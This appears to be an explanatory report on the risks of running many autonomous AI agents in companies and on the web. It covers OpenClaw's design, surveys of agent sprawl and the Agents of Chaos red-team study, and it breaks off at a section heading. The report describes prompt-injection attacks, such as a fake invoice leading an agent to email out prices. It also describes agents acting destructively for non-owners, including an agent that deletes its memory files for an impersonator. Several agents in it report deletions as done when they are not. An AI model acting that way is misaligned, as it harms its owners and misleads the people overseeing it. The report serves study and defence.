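# Large numbers of autonomous AI agents in organisations and on the open web: how they go wrong and how the risks are argued

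## What it means to run many agents at once

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a browser, an email account or a command line. Someone gives it a goal, and it plans and acts over many steps, often without anyone approving each one. An agent can send an email or delete a file itself, whereas a chatbot's answer has no effect until a person acts on it.

Companies and individuals have quickly come to run large numbers of these agents on internal networks and the public web. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the dangers of AI systems that interact with one another, described such systems as still rare. By early 2026, Moltbook, a social network for agents only, had registered 2.6 million of them within weeks of opening, according to *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026).

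### The loop inside one agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. Its input, called the context, contains instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold, assembles the context, sends it to the model and checks the reply for a tool call, which is a request to run a command, fetch a page or send a message. If the scaffold finds one, it carries out the request, adds the result to the context and sends it all back to the model. This loop repeats until a reply contains no tool call.

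Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for programmers building on its Claude models, describes a short job in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in one file of a program. The model's first reply is a request to run the tests, and the scaffold returns output listing three failures. Its second reply is a request to read two files. Its third proposes an edit and another test run, and all the tests pass. Its fourth is plain text reporting that the bug is fixed, so the loop stops. The user's one request led to five actions, and bigger jobs can chain dozens of tool calls.

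Anthropic sets no default limit on the loop's turns or spending, though it recommends a budget for agents in regular use, because a vague request like "improve this codebase" can run for a long time. The programmer can choose which tool calls go ahead automatically, which need approval and which the scaffold blocks. When a call is blocked, the model receives a rejection as the result and typically tries another approach or reports that it couldn't proceed. One of the standard tools launches further agents, so a single request can set several loops running. An agent that hands out work in this way is called an orchestrator, and the agents that receive the work are called subagents.

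The loop also has a built-in weakness, because the model receives both the owner's instructions and the contents of a stranger's web page as text in its context. Only labels, wording and training separate the text it should obey from the text it should only read. Prompt injection occurs when an agent wrongly treats text in a page, email or message as an instruction.

### What keeps an agent going between tasks

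The agent in Anthropic's example stops once the tests pass. OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that people run on their own computers or on rented servers, uses the same loop for an agent that stays available for further tasks. It connects a model of the owner's choice to messaging apps, tools, memory and a scheduler. Shapira and colleagues, who spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents misbehave, describe how its parts fitted together in February 2026.

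A model carries nothing over from one session to the next, so OpenClaw keeps the agent's memory in plain text files. Separate files hold the agent's rules and priorities, its persona and tone, and what it knows about the user. The scaffold adds these to the context on every turn, along with a file of long-term memories if the session is private. The agent also writes a daily log and can search its old notes. Before compressing a conversation that has grown too long, the scaffold prompts the model to save anything important. Owners can add "standing orders", which give the agent permanent authority over a defined area of work.

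The agent can edit all of these files, including its own operating instructions. This is convenient because an owner can mention once, in chat, that meetings should never start before ten, and the agent can make that a lasting rule. But the agent will also reread a bad edit to its instruction files on every later turn, no matter who prompted the edit or whether the owner noticed it. OpenClaw's default instructions list reviewing and updating long-term memory among the tasks the agent may do without asking.

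Agents can also run on a timer. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes the original design, in which the scaffold started a turn every 30 minutes by default (every hour for owners who signed in through Anthropic) and prompted the agent to work through a checklist. If nothing needed attention, the agent replied with a fixed phrase and the scaffold discarded it, so the owner saw nothing. Separate scheduled tasks ran at set times, for instance to send a briefing at seven each morning.

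OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release has since merged the two by making check-ins ordinary scheduled jobs. It also retired the old checklist file. First-time setup now creates one job named "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes, as check-ins did before (OpenClaw, *Heartbeat migration*). Jobs can also run once, follow a calendar, or start when some event occurs, such as another program finishing. An agent on a recurring job can set the time of its own next check, within bounds (OpenClaw, *Automation schedules*). The output can go to a chat channel, to another program or nowhere (OpenClaw, *Automations*). OpenClaw has some safeguards, such as switching off a recurring job that fails ten times in a row.

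OpenClaw agents can in principle work around the clock, but Shapira and colleagues found that scheduled tasks often failed to start, memory between sessions was unreliable, and the agents mostly asked people for detailed instructions even after being told to act on their own. An upgrade during the study fixed some of the faults, but the agents still didn't organise long-running work without explicit instructions. It is unclear how much weight to give these findings, because the models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, have since been superseded and the scaffold has changed a good deal.

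### Models, instances, owners and providers

Raschka complains in *Components of A Coding Agent* that people treat the model and the product around it as one thing. This confusion gets worse with many agents. The model is the trained network. An instance is one running copy of an agent, and any number of instances can use the same model. The provider is the company that supplies the model. The owner is the person or organisation that sets up the agent and can change or stop it. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, six agents ran on two models, four on Kimi and two on Claude.

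A provider shapes what an agent does mainly through training, and an owner does so through instruction files and tool permissions. An owner who rewrites an instruction file changes one agent or one fleet, while a provider that updates a model on its own servers changes every instance that calls it. Everyone else who writes to the agent is a non-owner, whether a colleague, a customer or a stranger. Shapira and colleagues warn that a displayed name does not prove authority.

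In 2025 the computer scientist Reuth Mirsky proposed a scale of agent autonomy with six levels, from L0 (no autonomy) to L5 (full autonomy). The step from L2 to L3 matters most here. An L2 agent can carry out well-defined sub-tasks by itself, and an L3 agent can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person before it gets stuck. *Agents of Chaos*, which Mirsky co-wrote with Shapira and others, puts its OpenClaw agents at L2 because they sent email, ran commands and managed files but couldn't reliably tell when a task was beyond them or when to defer to the owner.

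An agent's level does not indicate how much damage it can do. Some of those L2 agents had unrestricted use of a command line. L2 agents lack the judgement to ask for help at the right moment. The owner of a single agent can make up for this by watching it, but the owner of a thousand depends on each of them to ask.

### Inside the company and out on the web

On an intranet, a company's internal network, an agent works among people who trust each other and tend to take internal messages as genuine. It may use passwords or access keys that a whole team shares. Much of what it can read is confidential, and things can go wrong without an attacker, for example if the agent passes a salary file to someone who simply asked for it. The company's great advantage is that an administrator can, in principle, find any agent on the network and switch it off.

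Default settings can be safe only where that trust exists. Several agents can share one OpenClaw Gateway, the program that connects them to models and messaging apps. After a recent change, OpenClaw warned people upgrading shared Gateways that agents with the relevant tools could now read and search other agents' conversations, including those of other users, unless someone restricted their access. It advised users who don't trust one another to run separate Gateways. The default may be harmless or even useful for a small team, but it plainly isn't harmless for a department that handles staff complaints.

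The open web has no such administrator. An agent there reads pages and messages from strangers, some of whom write text to mislead agents. It also deals with other agents whose owners it can't identify and whose interests may conflict with its own owner's. The owner of a misbehaving agent may be in another country or may have forgotten about it.

The two settings overlap. A company's email inbox is internal, but anyone can put text in it. OpenClaw treats this as a danger in its feature that starts an agent when mail arrives. The feature is off by default, accepts only authenticated senders on an approved list, and starts a restricted agent that can't send or alter mail. An agent with access to both internal files and an ordinary browser operates fully in both settings.

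### From one agent to thousands

The most basic difference between agents and employees is that agents can be copied. The thousandth employee costs about as much to recruit and train as the first. Training a leading model is very expensive, but as Hammond and colleagues point out, software is easy to duplicate, so developers can spread that cost over millions of instances. Once a company has one agent working, adding another takes some computing time and a little setup.

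Faults that are rare in a single agent become frequent across many. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent takes a harmful action on one turn in 10,000. An agent that runs only its half-hourly check takes 48 turns a day, so it would take a harmful action about once every seven months. A thousand such agents would together take about five harmful actions a day.

That sum assumes that the failures are independent, which they may not be when the agents are copies of one model. Copies have the same training, so they share many habits and blind spots. A thousand copies may all misread an ambiguous memo in the same way at the same time, whereas a thousand clerks would misread it in different ways and some would query it. Copies won't always behave alike, because they can have different instructions and memories, and the model's output has some randomness. Still, an owner with a thousand agents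 on one model may see months of good behaviour followed by hundreds of failures at once.

When many agents run at once, they also answer each other's messages, edit the same files and bid in the same markets. Testing one agent at a time won't reveal the effects of these interactions. Hammond and colleagues argue that even if every agent did exactly what its owner wanted, agents whose owners have opposed interests could end up in conflict, and an error that does little harm in one agent could compound as it spread through a network of them.

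### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in groups of agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal. For example, two flatmates both want milk, but each assumes the other will buy it, so neither does. Similarly, two coding agents may try to fix the same program but undo each other's repairs.

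In conflict, the agents have different goals and fail to cooperate. For example, neighbours who share a well during a drought each pump as much as they can, and the well runs dry even though every pump works as its owner intended.

Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition. For example, two facing petrol stations stop undercutting each other, perhaps without discussing it, and drivers pay more. Markets are the standard case, but the idea also applies to safety. A company that uses one agent to check another's work doesn't want the two to cooperate too closely.

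The scheme works best when each agent's goal is clear. The goals of language-model agents are often unclear because they depend at any moment on the agent's training, its owner's files and whatever text it has just read. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that some dangers come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability and have little to do with their objectives.

They also name seven risk factors, conditions that can bring about these failures whatever the agents' precise incentives. The factors overlap, and the list may not be complete:

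- Information asymmetries: some agents have information that others lack, which can lead to misunderstanding, deception or conflict.
- Network effects: a small change in the agents, or in which of them are connected, can transform the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training, and people's choices about which agents to deploy, can favour undesirable traits.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that keep adapting to each other can enter feedback loops that nobody can predict.
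- Commitment and trust: agents that can't make believable promises may miss bargains that would have helped everyone involved.
- Emergent agency: a combination of harmless parts can have abilities or goals that none of the parts has alone.
- Multi-agent security: groups of agents open up new kinds of attack and new weak points.

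## How organisations come to run agents they have not counted

Many companies don't know how many agents they have, which makes all of these conditions harder to manage. Agent sprawl happens when an organisation's agents multiply beyond what it can list, assign to an owner or supervise. It can happen without anyone being reckless. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for computer security, says in *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) that making an automated workflow can feel like assembling a shortcut, and few employees would think to ask permission for that.

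### How agents arrive

Low-code builders let people assemble an agent from menus and templates, without programming. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a university catalogue of 30 prominent agent products, includes 13 platforms for automating business tasks, most of which offer a visual builder. On HubSpot's platform, for example, a user fills in the blanks of a ready-made prompt. The person building an agent makes every choice at the design stage, but the finished agent may start whenever an email arrives or a database record changes. The index reports six products whose agents often run this way, with nobody involved while they work.

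Some agents are features that a supplier adds to software the company already has. When someone switches one on, there may be no new purchase for the IT department to review. The agent can use permissions that the company granted to the software or its users long before.

Employees also bring their own agents to work. OpenClaw, the open-source scaffold from the previous section, can reach a company's Slack messages, calendars and shared drives through the same consent screen that any app shows, according to Reco's *The State of Agent Security 2026* (2026). Once the employee clicks "allow", a personal agent on a home computer can read company files. IT staff call agents they never approved "unsanctioned" or "shadow" agents.

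A coding agent acting as an orchestrator can launch subagents on its own, and these can finish and shut down within one job. A monthly inventory might list the orchestrator but miss the subagents. Agents have also spread fastest in coding. Anthropic reports that on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the proportion of projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled after late 2025.

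Agents can also go uncounted when nobody cleans up after a trial project. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders and found that companies had shelved or discontinued about 30% of their agent pilots. Mascellino (2026) reported in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* that many of those agents still had working credentials, the passwords or keys that let them into company systems.

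### One agent and its owner

Suppose Ines, who pays suppliers at a wholesaler, uses a low-code tool to make an agent that reads invoices from a mailbox and copies the amounts into a spreadsheet. To connect the agent to both, she signs in with her own account. The agent can now open whatever Ines can open in those systems, including a folder of contracts it does not need.

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Of these, 31% said their agents worked under a human user's identity and 43% said their agents used shared accounts (respondents could give several answers). Nearly three-quarters agreed that agents often get more access than their tasks require.

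In the spring Ines wants the agent to check invoices against orders, so she connects it to the purchasing system. She uses her department's shared account because that is quicker than requesting a new one. In the summer she lets the agent email suppliers about missing order numbers. Each change takes a few minutes and saves hours of work. But the agent now reads text from strangers, can look up what the wholesaler pays every supplier, and can send messages outside the company. A prompt injection hidden in a fake invoice could lead it to email out the price list, which it could not have done in its first week. Reco examined 500 published tool packages for agents and found a similar combination, with about 62% able to both read local files and reach the internet. A person who installs one for the first ability may never think about the second.

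Ines leaves in the autumn. The IT department disables her account, and the agent loses access to the mailbox and the spreadsheet. It would have stopped for good if it had used only her account, but it also uses the shared one. When the spreadsheet stops filling up, a colleague reconnects everything through the shared account, and the agent works again. The colleague thinks of the agent as a feature of the spreadsheet. If it later alters an order, the purchasing system's records will show only the name of the shared account, which a dozen clerks also use.

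Nobody at the wholesaler has a reason to retire an agent that the company never formally took on. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reported that only 21% of respondents to a survey for the vendor Token Security had a formal process for shutting agents down. Microsoft's *Agent sprawl is the next identity sprawl* recommends that every agent have a named human sponsor who checks that it is still needed. A sponsor would at least have asked about the agent when Ines resigned.

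### What the surveys found

More than 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have active agents, according to Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026), the announcement of its Cyber Pulse report. Microsoft took this figure from its own usage records for November 2025. It counted only agents built with two of its products, Copilot Studio and Agent Builder, which leaves out agents built with other companies' tools. An agent was "active" if the company had put it into service and it had dealt with a user, or run by itself, at least once in 28 days. A large company with a single agent, used once in that period, would therefore qualify. The figure is good evidence that most of these companies have at least one agent, but it doesn't show how many they have.

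Cyber Pulse's other headline figure is much weaker. Microsoft announced that nearly one in three employees use unapproved agents at work, but the 29% behind this claim comes from a survey of 1,725 data security leaders. They may have been describing their own habits or guessing at their colleagues', and neither would measure the share of employees who use such agents.

In the survey for Token Security, 68% of 418 IT and security professionals claimed high visibility into their organisation's agents, yet 82% had discovered at least one unknown agent in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. If the 68% and 82% figures both cover the whole sample, at least half the respondents claimed high visibility and had also found an unknown agent. The Cloud Security Alliance presents this as misplaced confidence. That is only partly fair, because companies find unknown agents by looking for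 them, and a company that never looks will report none. But people who have repeatedly found unknown agents within a year have little reason to think their list of agents is now complete.

Similarly, 47% of respondents to EMA's August 2026 survey couldn't reliably list all their agents, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026). About 43% ran between six and 20 distinct agents, and nearly 40% ran more. Although 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 33% limited each agent to the access its task required. About 11% gave agents the full permissions of whoever deployed them, as Ines did.

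In October, Cisco published a survey by its subsidiary Splunk of 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering. Palmer (2026) reports in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* that 38% said nobody in their organisation had clear responsibility for monitoring AI, and 42% said the main difficulty was that the job belonged to a different team. But 86% said AI had helped them detect IT or security problems faster.

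Reco used records of software activity at 62 large enterprises (Lagonsin, 2026, *Four in five AI tools lack IT oversight, Reco finds*). Only 20% of the AI tools it observed had approval from IT or security staff, compared with 79% of outside applications in general. Such records don't depend on what managers remember or admit, but many of the AI tools Reco counted may not be agents.

An uncounted agent can also run up a bill. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports a small survey in which VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked 107 enterprises how they controlled agents' spending. About 22 of them (21%) relied on checking the logs afterwards.

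### Why nobody can add these figures together

The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports another of its surveys, this one for the vendor Zenity. The table lists it with the others.

| Source | What the sponsor or publisher sells | Who or what it covered | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, usage records | Agent builders, security software | Fortune 500 use of two Microsoft products | Agents with any activity in 28 days |
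| Microsoft, survey | The same | 1,725 data security leaders | Employees' use of unsanctioned agents |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | Agent identity security | 418 IT and security professionals | Unknown agents or workflows; "incidents" |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | Agent security and governance | 445 IT and security professionals | Unsanctioned agents; security incidents |
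| Baron for Aembit | Access management for agents | 228 IT and security professionals | Agents' accounts and permissions |
| EMA for Cequence Security | Protection for agents and software interfaces | 202 leaders at firms with 1,000 or more staff | Out-of-scope actions, including near misses |
| Lagonsin on Reco | Oversight of AI tools and agents | Records from 62 large enterprises | AI tools of all kinds |
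| Palmer on Splunk | Monitoring software | 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff | Responsibility for monitoring AI |
| Plumb on VentureBeat | News and research | 107 enterprises | Spending controls; multi-step systems |

The word "agent" covers very different things in these surveys. Only 16% of VentureBeat's respondents said that more than half of their systems were complex, multi-step agents, and many of the rest were basic assistants. In an earlier Cloud Security Alliance survey for the vendor Strata, 58% of organisations estimated that they had between one and 100 agents, and the Alliance said the answers showed confusion about what an autonomous agent is. Baron found that 63% of respondents agreed that different teams in their organisation described agents inconsistently, so two departments of one company could give different totals, each correct under its own definition.

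The term "incident" is also unclear. The Token and EMA surveys both reported a figure of 65%, but the two figures don't confirm each other. In Token's survey, 65% had experienced an "AI agent-related incident", which the announcement doesn't define. In EMA's, 65% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. TechInformed breaks this down into 29% of all respondents who reported measurable harm and 36% who caught a near miss in time. Token's announcement also reports that 61% had data exposed, apparently counting only respondents who had incidents. That would be about 40% of its whole sample, compared with the 29% in EMA's survey who reported measurable harm of any kind.

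The Zenity survey found that 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent, 18 points lower than in the Token survey. The same pollster ran both surveys among the same kinds of professionals, with Zenity's a few months earlier. With samples of over 400, chance alone is unlikely to produce so large a gap. Incidents may have become more common between the two surveys, but differences in wording and in who chose to answer could explain the gap just as well.

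None of the surveys of professionals appears to have sampled companies at random. People who have had trouble with agents are probably more likely to answer a survey about agent security, and EMA included only organisations that were already deploying or evaluating agents. The choice of sample greatly affects adoption figures. In EMA's sample, 46% were scaling agents across several departments and another 31% were moving prototypes into production. By contrast, the research firm Ponemon found in March 2026 that 38% of its respondents' organisations had fully or partly adopted agents, according to ASIS International.

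Most of the sponsors sell a remedy for the problem that their survey describes. Token, Zenity and Aembit each paid for a Cloud Security Alliance survey and helped write the questions. Their involvement affects which questions people get and which answers make the headline, though it doesn't make the answers false. According to Baron's summary, for instance, 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. But the 68% is everyone except the 32% who could do so "very clearly", so it includes any who could do so fairly clearly. Zenity's chief executive said that agents routinely exceed their permissions at nine in ten organisations. In the survey, 8% said this never happens, but the rest may include organisations where it happens rarely, and the headline figure in the same announcement is 53%.

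Some figures also change when other publications repeat them. SecureWorld presents EMA's 29% as a share of the companies with an out-of-scope action, which would cut the overall proportion harmed to about 19%. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 62% of the tool packages Reco examined could run commands, read files and reach the internet, but Reco puts the share with all three abilities at two in five. Reco's figure of 414 unsanctioned AI tools per 1,000 employees applies to small and mid-size firms, so it can't have come from the 62 large enterprises.

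### Measurements that don't come from security vendors

Official statistics show far less AI use in business than vendors' surveys might suggest. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of American businesses used AI of any kind in a given two-week period between December 2025 and May 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the figure was 37%. About 117,000 businesses responded to the Bureau's AI supplement, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), but that was only around 10% of those approached.

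The Bureau asks about AI in general, so its figure is a rough ceiling on the share of businesses that knowingly run agents. It may miss agents that the person filling in the form has never heard of. The figure is compatible with Microsoft's for the Fortune 500, because most businesses are far smaller. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports AI use of 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. In November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so part of any rise across that date may come from the new wording.

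Individual use also looks lower than the Zenity survey suggests. In that survey, 43% of organisations said that more than half of their employees used agents regularly. But in LayerX usage data included in Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), fewer than a fifth of enterprise users wrote a prompt to any AI tool in a given week. Akamai sells security too, and "regularly" may mean less than weekly, but Zenity's respondents probably overestimated how much their colleagues used agents or counted chatbots as agents.

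The AI Agent Index is independent of the security vendors and strict about what it includes. Staufer and colleagues call existing definitions of an agent "nebulous" and use four tests instead of a new definition. A product must work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, be able to change things outside the conversation, and cope with new or loosely specified tasks. It must also be widely used or come from a major developer. They started with 95 candidates and kept 30. The index counts products, so it can't show how many instances any company runs.

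It does, however, support the vendors' claim that companies struggle to keep track of their agents. For 12 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user hit a limit. Four products had no documented way to stop an agent, and on some business platforms the only choices were to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. They used public documents up to the end of 2025, and suppliers may have added controls since. Together with the surveys, these findings make it very likely that many companies with agents lack a complete list of them. The surveys used different questions to address this point, and their respondents were mostly admitting to a failing in their own organisations. No independent source supports a particular percentage, and the incident rates have no outside check.

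The AI laboratories hold some of the best data on what agents do. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, from The Decoder, reports that Anthropic examined millions of interactions and found that software engineering made up nearly half of all tool calls by agents using its models through its public programming interface, while other industries had barely started. A later study covered about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, from about 235,000 people. Anthropic sells agents and sees only the use of its own models, but its records of activity are better evidence than a manager's estimate. They suggest that when a company outside software reports dozens of agents, many of them may be doing little.

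Tool calls and sessions still aren't a count of agents. One agent can make thousands of calls, and a provider can't tell whether the customer's IT department knows about it. Usage statistics built around people can also miss agents that start work without a person. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a proposal for measuring how companies take up AI, assumes that a human starts each interaction it counts, and acknowledges that this holds unevenly for current systems. It would not hold for Ines's agent, which starts when an invoice arrives.

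## Whose instructions an agent follows

The invoices that start Ines's agent come from outside the company, and a sender can write anything in them. Suppose one contains the line "please update our bank details as follows". A clerk would recognise this as a supplier's request and check it before changing anything. An agent has to work out whether the line is an instruction or just part of the document, and whether its author has any right to give instructions. Agents get both of these wrong. During 2026 they became much better at ignoring orders hidden in documents, but there is less evidence that they improved at judging who is entitled to give orders.

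### Why orders and information look alike

An agent's instructions and the material it reads share one context, so the model relies largely on training to give its owner's text more weight. This may fail on wording unlike anything in the training. Conventional software can separate commands from data more strictly. For example, a well-written payroll program stores whatever someone types in the "name" box as a name and never runs it as a command.

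In a prompt injection attack, an agent wrongly treats text it reads as an instruction. The attack is direct if the attacker types the text into a conversation with the agent, and indirect if the attacker leaves it in material the agent will read while doing another job. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a set of automated attacks on OpenClaw-style agents, assumes an attacker who can only leave text in places such as emails, web pages and files. The agent comes across this text while carrying out a harmless request from its owner.

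Displayed names are no more reliable, because on many chat services anyone can change theirs to the owner's in a few seconds. An employee might notice that a message didn't sound like their boss, or go and ask in person, but the model has only the name, the wording and whatever account details the scaffold passes along.

When an agent mistakes a stranger for its owner, it can make a tool call on the stranger's instructions, and the computer that receives the call typically checks only whether the agent's account has permission. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) points out that OpenClaw typically runs with the same privileges as its user, so the computer treats a deletion by the agent like a deletion by the user. The paper does not present this as a bug that a patch could remove, because OpenClaw is meant to act as the user.

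### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira and colleagues studied what happens when many people can talk to the same agents. They put six OpenClaw agents on two servers of Discord, a group-chat service. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5 and shared a server belonging to a researcher called Chris. Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared one belonging to Andy. Each agent had its own rented virtual machine, email access and unrestricted use of a command line. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to break them. The paper contains eleven case studies, most of which show agents failing, and five more in which the attack didn't work as planned.

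Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement went against OpenClaw's security advice, which is that people the owner doesn't trust should have no direct channel to the agent. The arrangement makes the study a harsh test of a personal assistant that talks only to its owner, but a reasonable test of an agent placed in a busy group chat.

The agents did most of what non-owners asked, as long as it didn't look harmful. A researcher with no authority over Doug and Mira had them list folders, create and move files, and show what the files contained. Doug refused to arrange a meeting with Andy, but disclosed Andy's private email address in the process. Another researcher, Aditya, told another agent, Ash, that an email had gone missing, accused it of a privacy breach, said time was running out and asked for a table of all recent messages. Ash returned 124 records, most of them unrelated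 to Aditya, and then the full text of nine unrelated emails.

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports something similar from more than 1,200 rounds of attacks on six agents of this type. The agents often treated requests to explore a computer system as ordinary troubleshooting, which is understandable because a technician would make the same requests. Such a request is often wrong only because of who is making it, and the agents had no dependable way to take that into account.

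Researchers gave an agent called Jarvis a fictional owner, Danny, and planted his Social Security number, bank account number and medical details in routine emails. Jarvis refused when a non-owner asked for the Social Security number, but sent the whole email unredacted when the same person asked for that instead. The agent seems to have reacted to the sensitive words in the first request without considering what the email would disclose.

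Ash recognised an impostor in one channel but accepted the same person as its owner in another. After Ash had turned down several suspicious requests, the researcher making them changed their displayed name to "Chris", the owner's name, and tried again in the same channel. Ash compared the account's permanent ID number with the owner's and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no access there to the earlier conversation or its own warnings, and it accepted the researcher as its owner. It deleted the files that held its memory, persona and tool settings, changed its name and reassigned administrative access. Ash could check ID numbers, but nothing in the new channel prompted it to do so.

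In one case, a researcher called Natalie emailed the agent Ash a fictional password and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash agreed, but then mentioned on a public channel that the secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it offered to reset its whole email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option. Natalie confirmed, and Ash wiped the setup and lost access to its mail. Chris, Ash's owner, had to reinstall the setup by hand.

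Ash stopped to ask before doing something drastic, as safety advice usually recommends, but it asked the person who wanted the damage done. Chris, who owned the email setup, learned of the plan only afterwards. Shapira and colleagues say that agents lack a "stakeholder model", meaning a consistent picture of whom the agent serves, who else its actions affect and what it owes each of them. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most recently, urgently or forcefully.

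### Reports that didn't match the facts

Ash reported that it had deleted the secret. Chris then checked the mailbox on the email company's website and found the message still there. Ash had wiped only its own connection to the mailbox.

Ash published a document that named six researchers without their consent, and one of them, Alex, demanded that it erase all trace of them. Ash removed the names from its memory files and announced that the record was gone, but a second researcher showed that the names were still in its current conversation. Ash also declared more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, then answered the next person who wrote. It couldn't have kept its word because it had no way to ignore messages.

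In another case, a researcher sent Ash a short chat request to keep a file updated and watch it for changes. Ash started two background programs, neither of which had a stopping condition. It accurately reported that the setup was complete, but did not mention that the programs would keep using the owner's computing resources indefinitely.

In the first two cases Ash had completed some step, such as resetting a program or editing a file, and reported that it had achieved the goal. It is hard to say whether this was dishonest, and Shapira and colleagues make no claim about what the agents believed. The practical problem is the same either way, because people and other agents use the report to decide what to do next, and an owner who reads "deleted" has no reason to look in the mailbox.

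Even an accurate report from an agent can leave out harm it has done. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts*, ran OpenClaw on 42 test cases with nine models. In each case the user's request was innocent, but an attacker had tampered with something the agent would consult, such as a memory entry or an add-on. The search for attacks favoured those in which the agent both finished the user's job and did the harm. Many such attacks worked. The user would have received the document or calendar entry they wanted, and only the full transcript would have shown what else the agent did.

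### When the agents refused

The agents also resisted several attempts to manipulate them. One researcher tried to get an agent to broadcast harmful instructions to other agents, first by encoding them, then by putting them in an image, then by faking system settings and official-looking tags. The agent decoded the text, read the image and refused each time, and its responses stayed consistent across more than 14 variations on the fake tags. Ash refused to forge the sender's address on an email, however harmless Natalie made it sound. Jarvis, which had handed over Danny's bank details, refused to alter them directly in the mail server's storage, even though the researcher argued at length that its setup was designed for that.

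Doug and Mira received an email from someone who claimed to be Andy and said that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both correctly rejected it as a trick. They checked by messaging Andy's Discord account to ask whether he was really Andy, and received a yes. If the email had been true, the impostor would have given the same answer, and the real Andy, locked out of his accounts, would have had no way to convince them. Doug and Mira then took each other's agreement as further confirmation, although both were relying on the same account.

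Doug also warned Mira about a person, without being asked. Natalie had separately asked both agents to move a file; Doug had refused and Mira had complied. Andy later reminded the two agents to check their email, and they posted summaries of their recent activity in a shared channel. After reading Mira's summary, Doug pointed out that Natalie was making the same series of requests to them both and called it social engineering, meaning manipulation to get access. Mira agreed to stop complying. But the researchers found no lasting note of this in Mira's memory files, so the new policy may not have lasted beyond the conversation. Agents could also pass on bad instructions through the same channel, which is the subject of the next section.

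Chris could also take back control when he was there. Alex spent more than an hour pressing Ash to leave the server, and Ash repeatedly agreed to go. When Chris then told Ash that the server was its own, Ash immediately decided to stay.

The damage in the four main cases came from agents being too responsive to people, with very little initiative of their own. As the account of OpenClaw's scheduler mentioned, the agents mostly waited for detailed instructions. It took several days to get the instructions right for an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. At first it kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop. People started most of the agents' actions, but there were exceptions. Shapira and colleagues describe one agent that set up an email service over several hours by researching providers, trying tools and fixing its own mistakes.

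### What the study can show

The aim was to find out whether certain failures were possible, and one example is enough to show that they are. If an agent gives a stranger 124 email records, then agents of that kind can do so, however often they refuse elsewhere.

The study can't show how often such failures happen. The researchers chose their targets, changed tactics when an agent refused and didn't document every failed attempt. Several of them tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. So the ratio of eleven case studies to five isn't a failure rate, and the five are poor evidence that an agent would resist the same trick next time.

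The case studies also don't allow a fair comparison of the two models. Ash and Jarvis, which did the most damage in the four main cases, both ran on Kimi K2.5. But the Claude agents had a different owner, were hosted on a different server and faced different attacks, and Ash appears in far more of the case studies than any other agent. A fair comparison would require testing both models on the same attacks many times.

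Shapira and colleagues separate contingent failures, which better engineering could probably fix, from fundamental ones, which may require a different design. Ash's missing delete button and the faults in the scheduler were contingent. The researchers count prompt injection as fundamental, because the model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. They take a similar view of agents' poor sense of their own limits. Some failures are partly contingent and partly fundamental. An engineer can give an agent a private place to work, but the agent may still post its notes in a public channel because it hasn't kept track of who can read what.

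They also class the false Chris as a fundamental problem, which seems too pessimistic for that particular attack. They note that if Ash's instructions included the owner's permanent ID number, Ash could check it in every channel. The scaffold could even check it before a message reached the model. Their pessimism is better justified for agents that work across many services, some of which offer no reliable ID. Checking the account also can't establish whether the owner wrote a piece of text or pasted it in from somewhere else.

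### What newer models have improved

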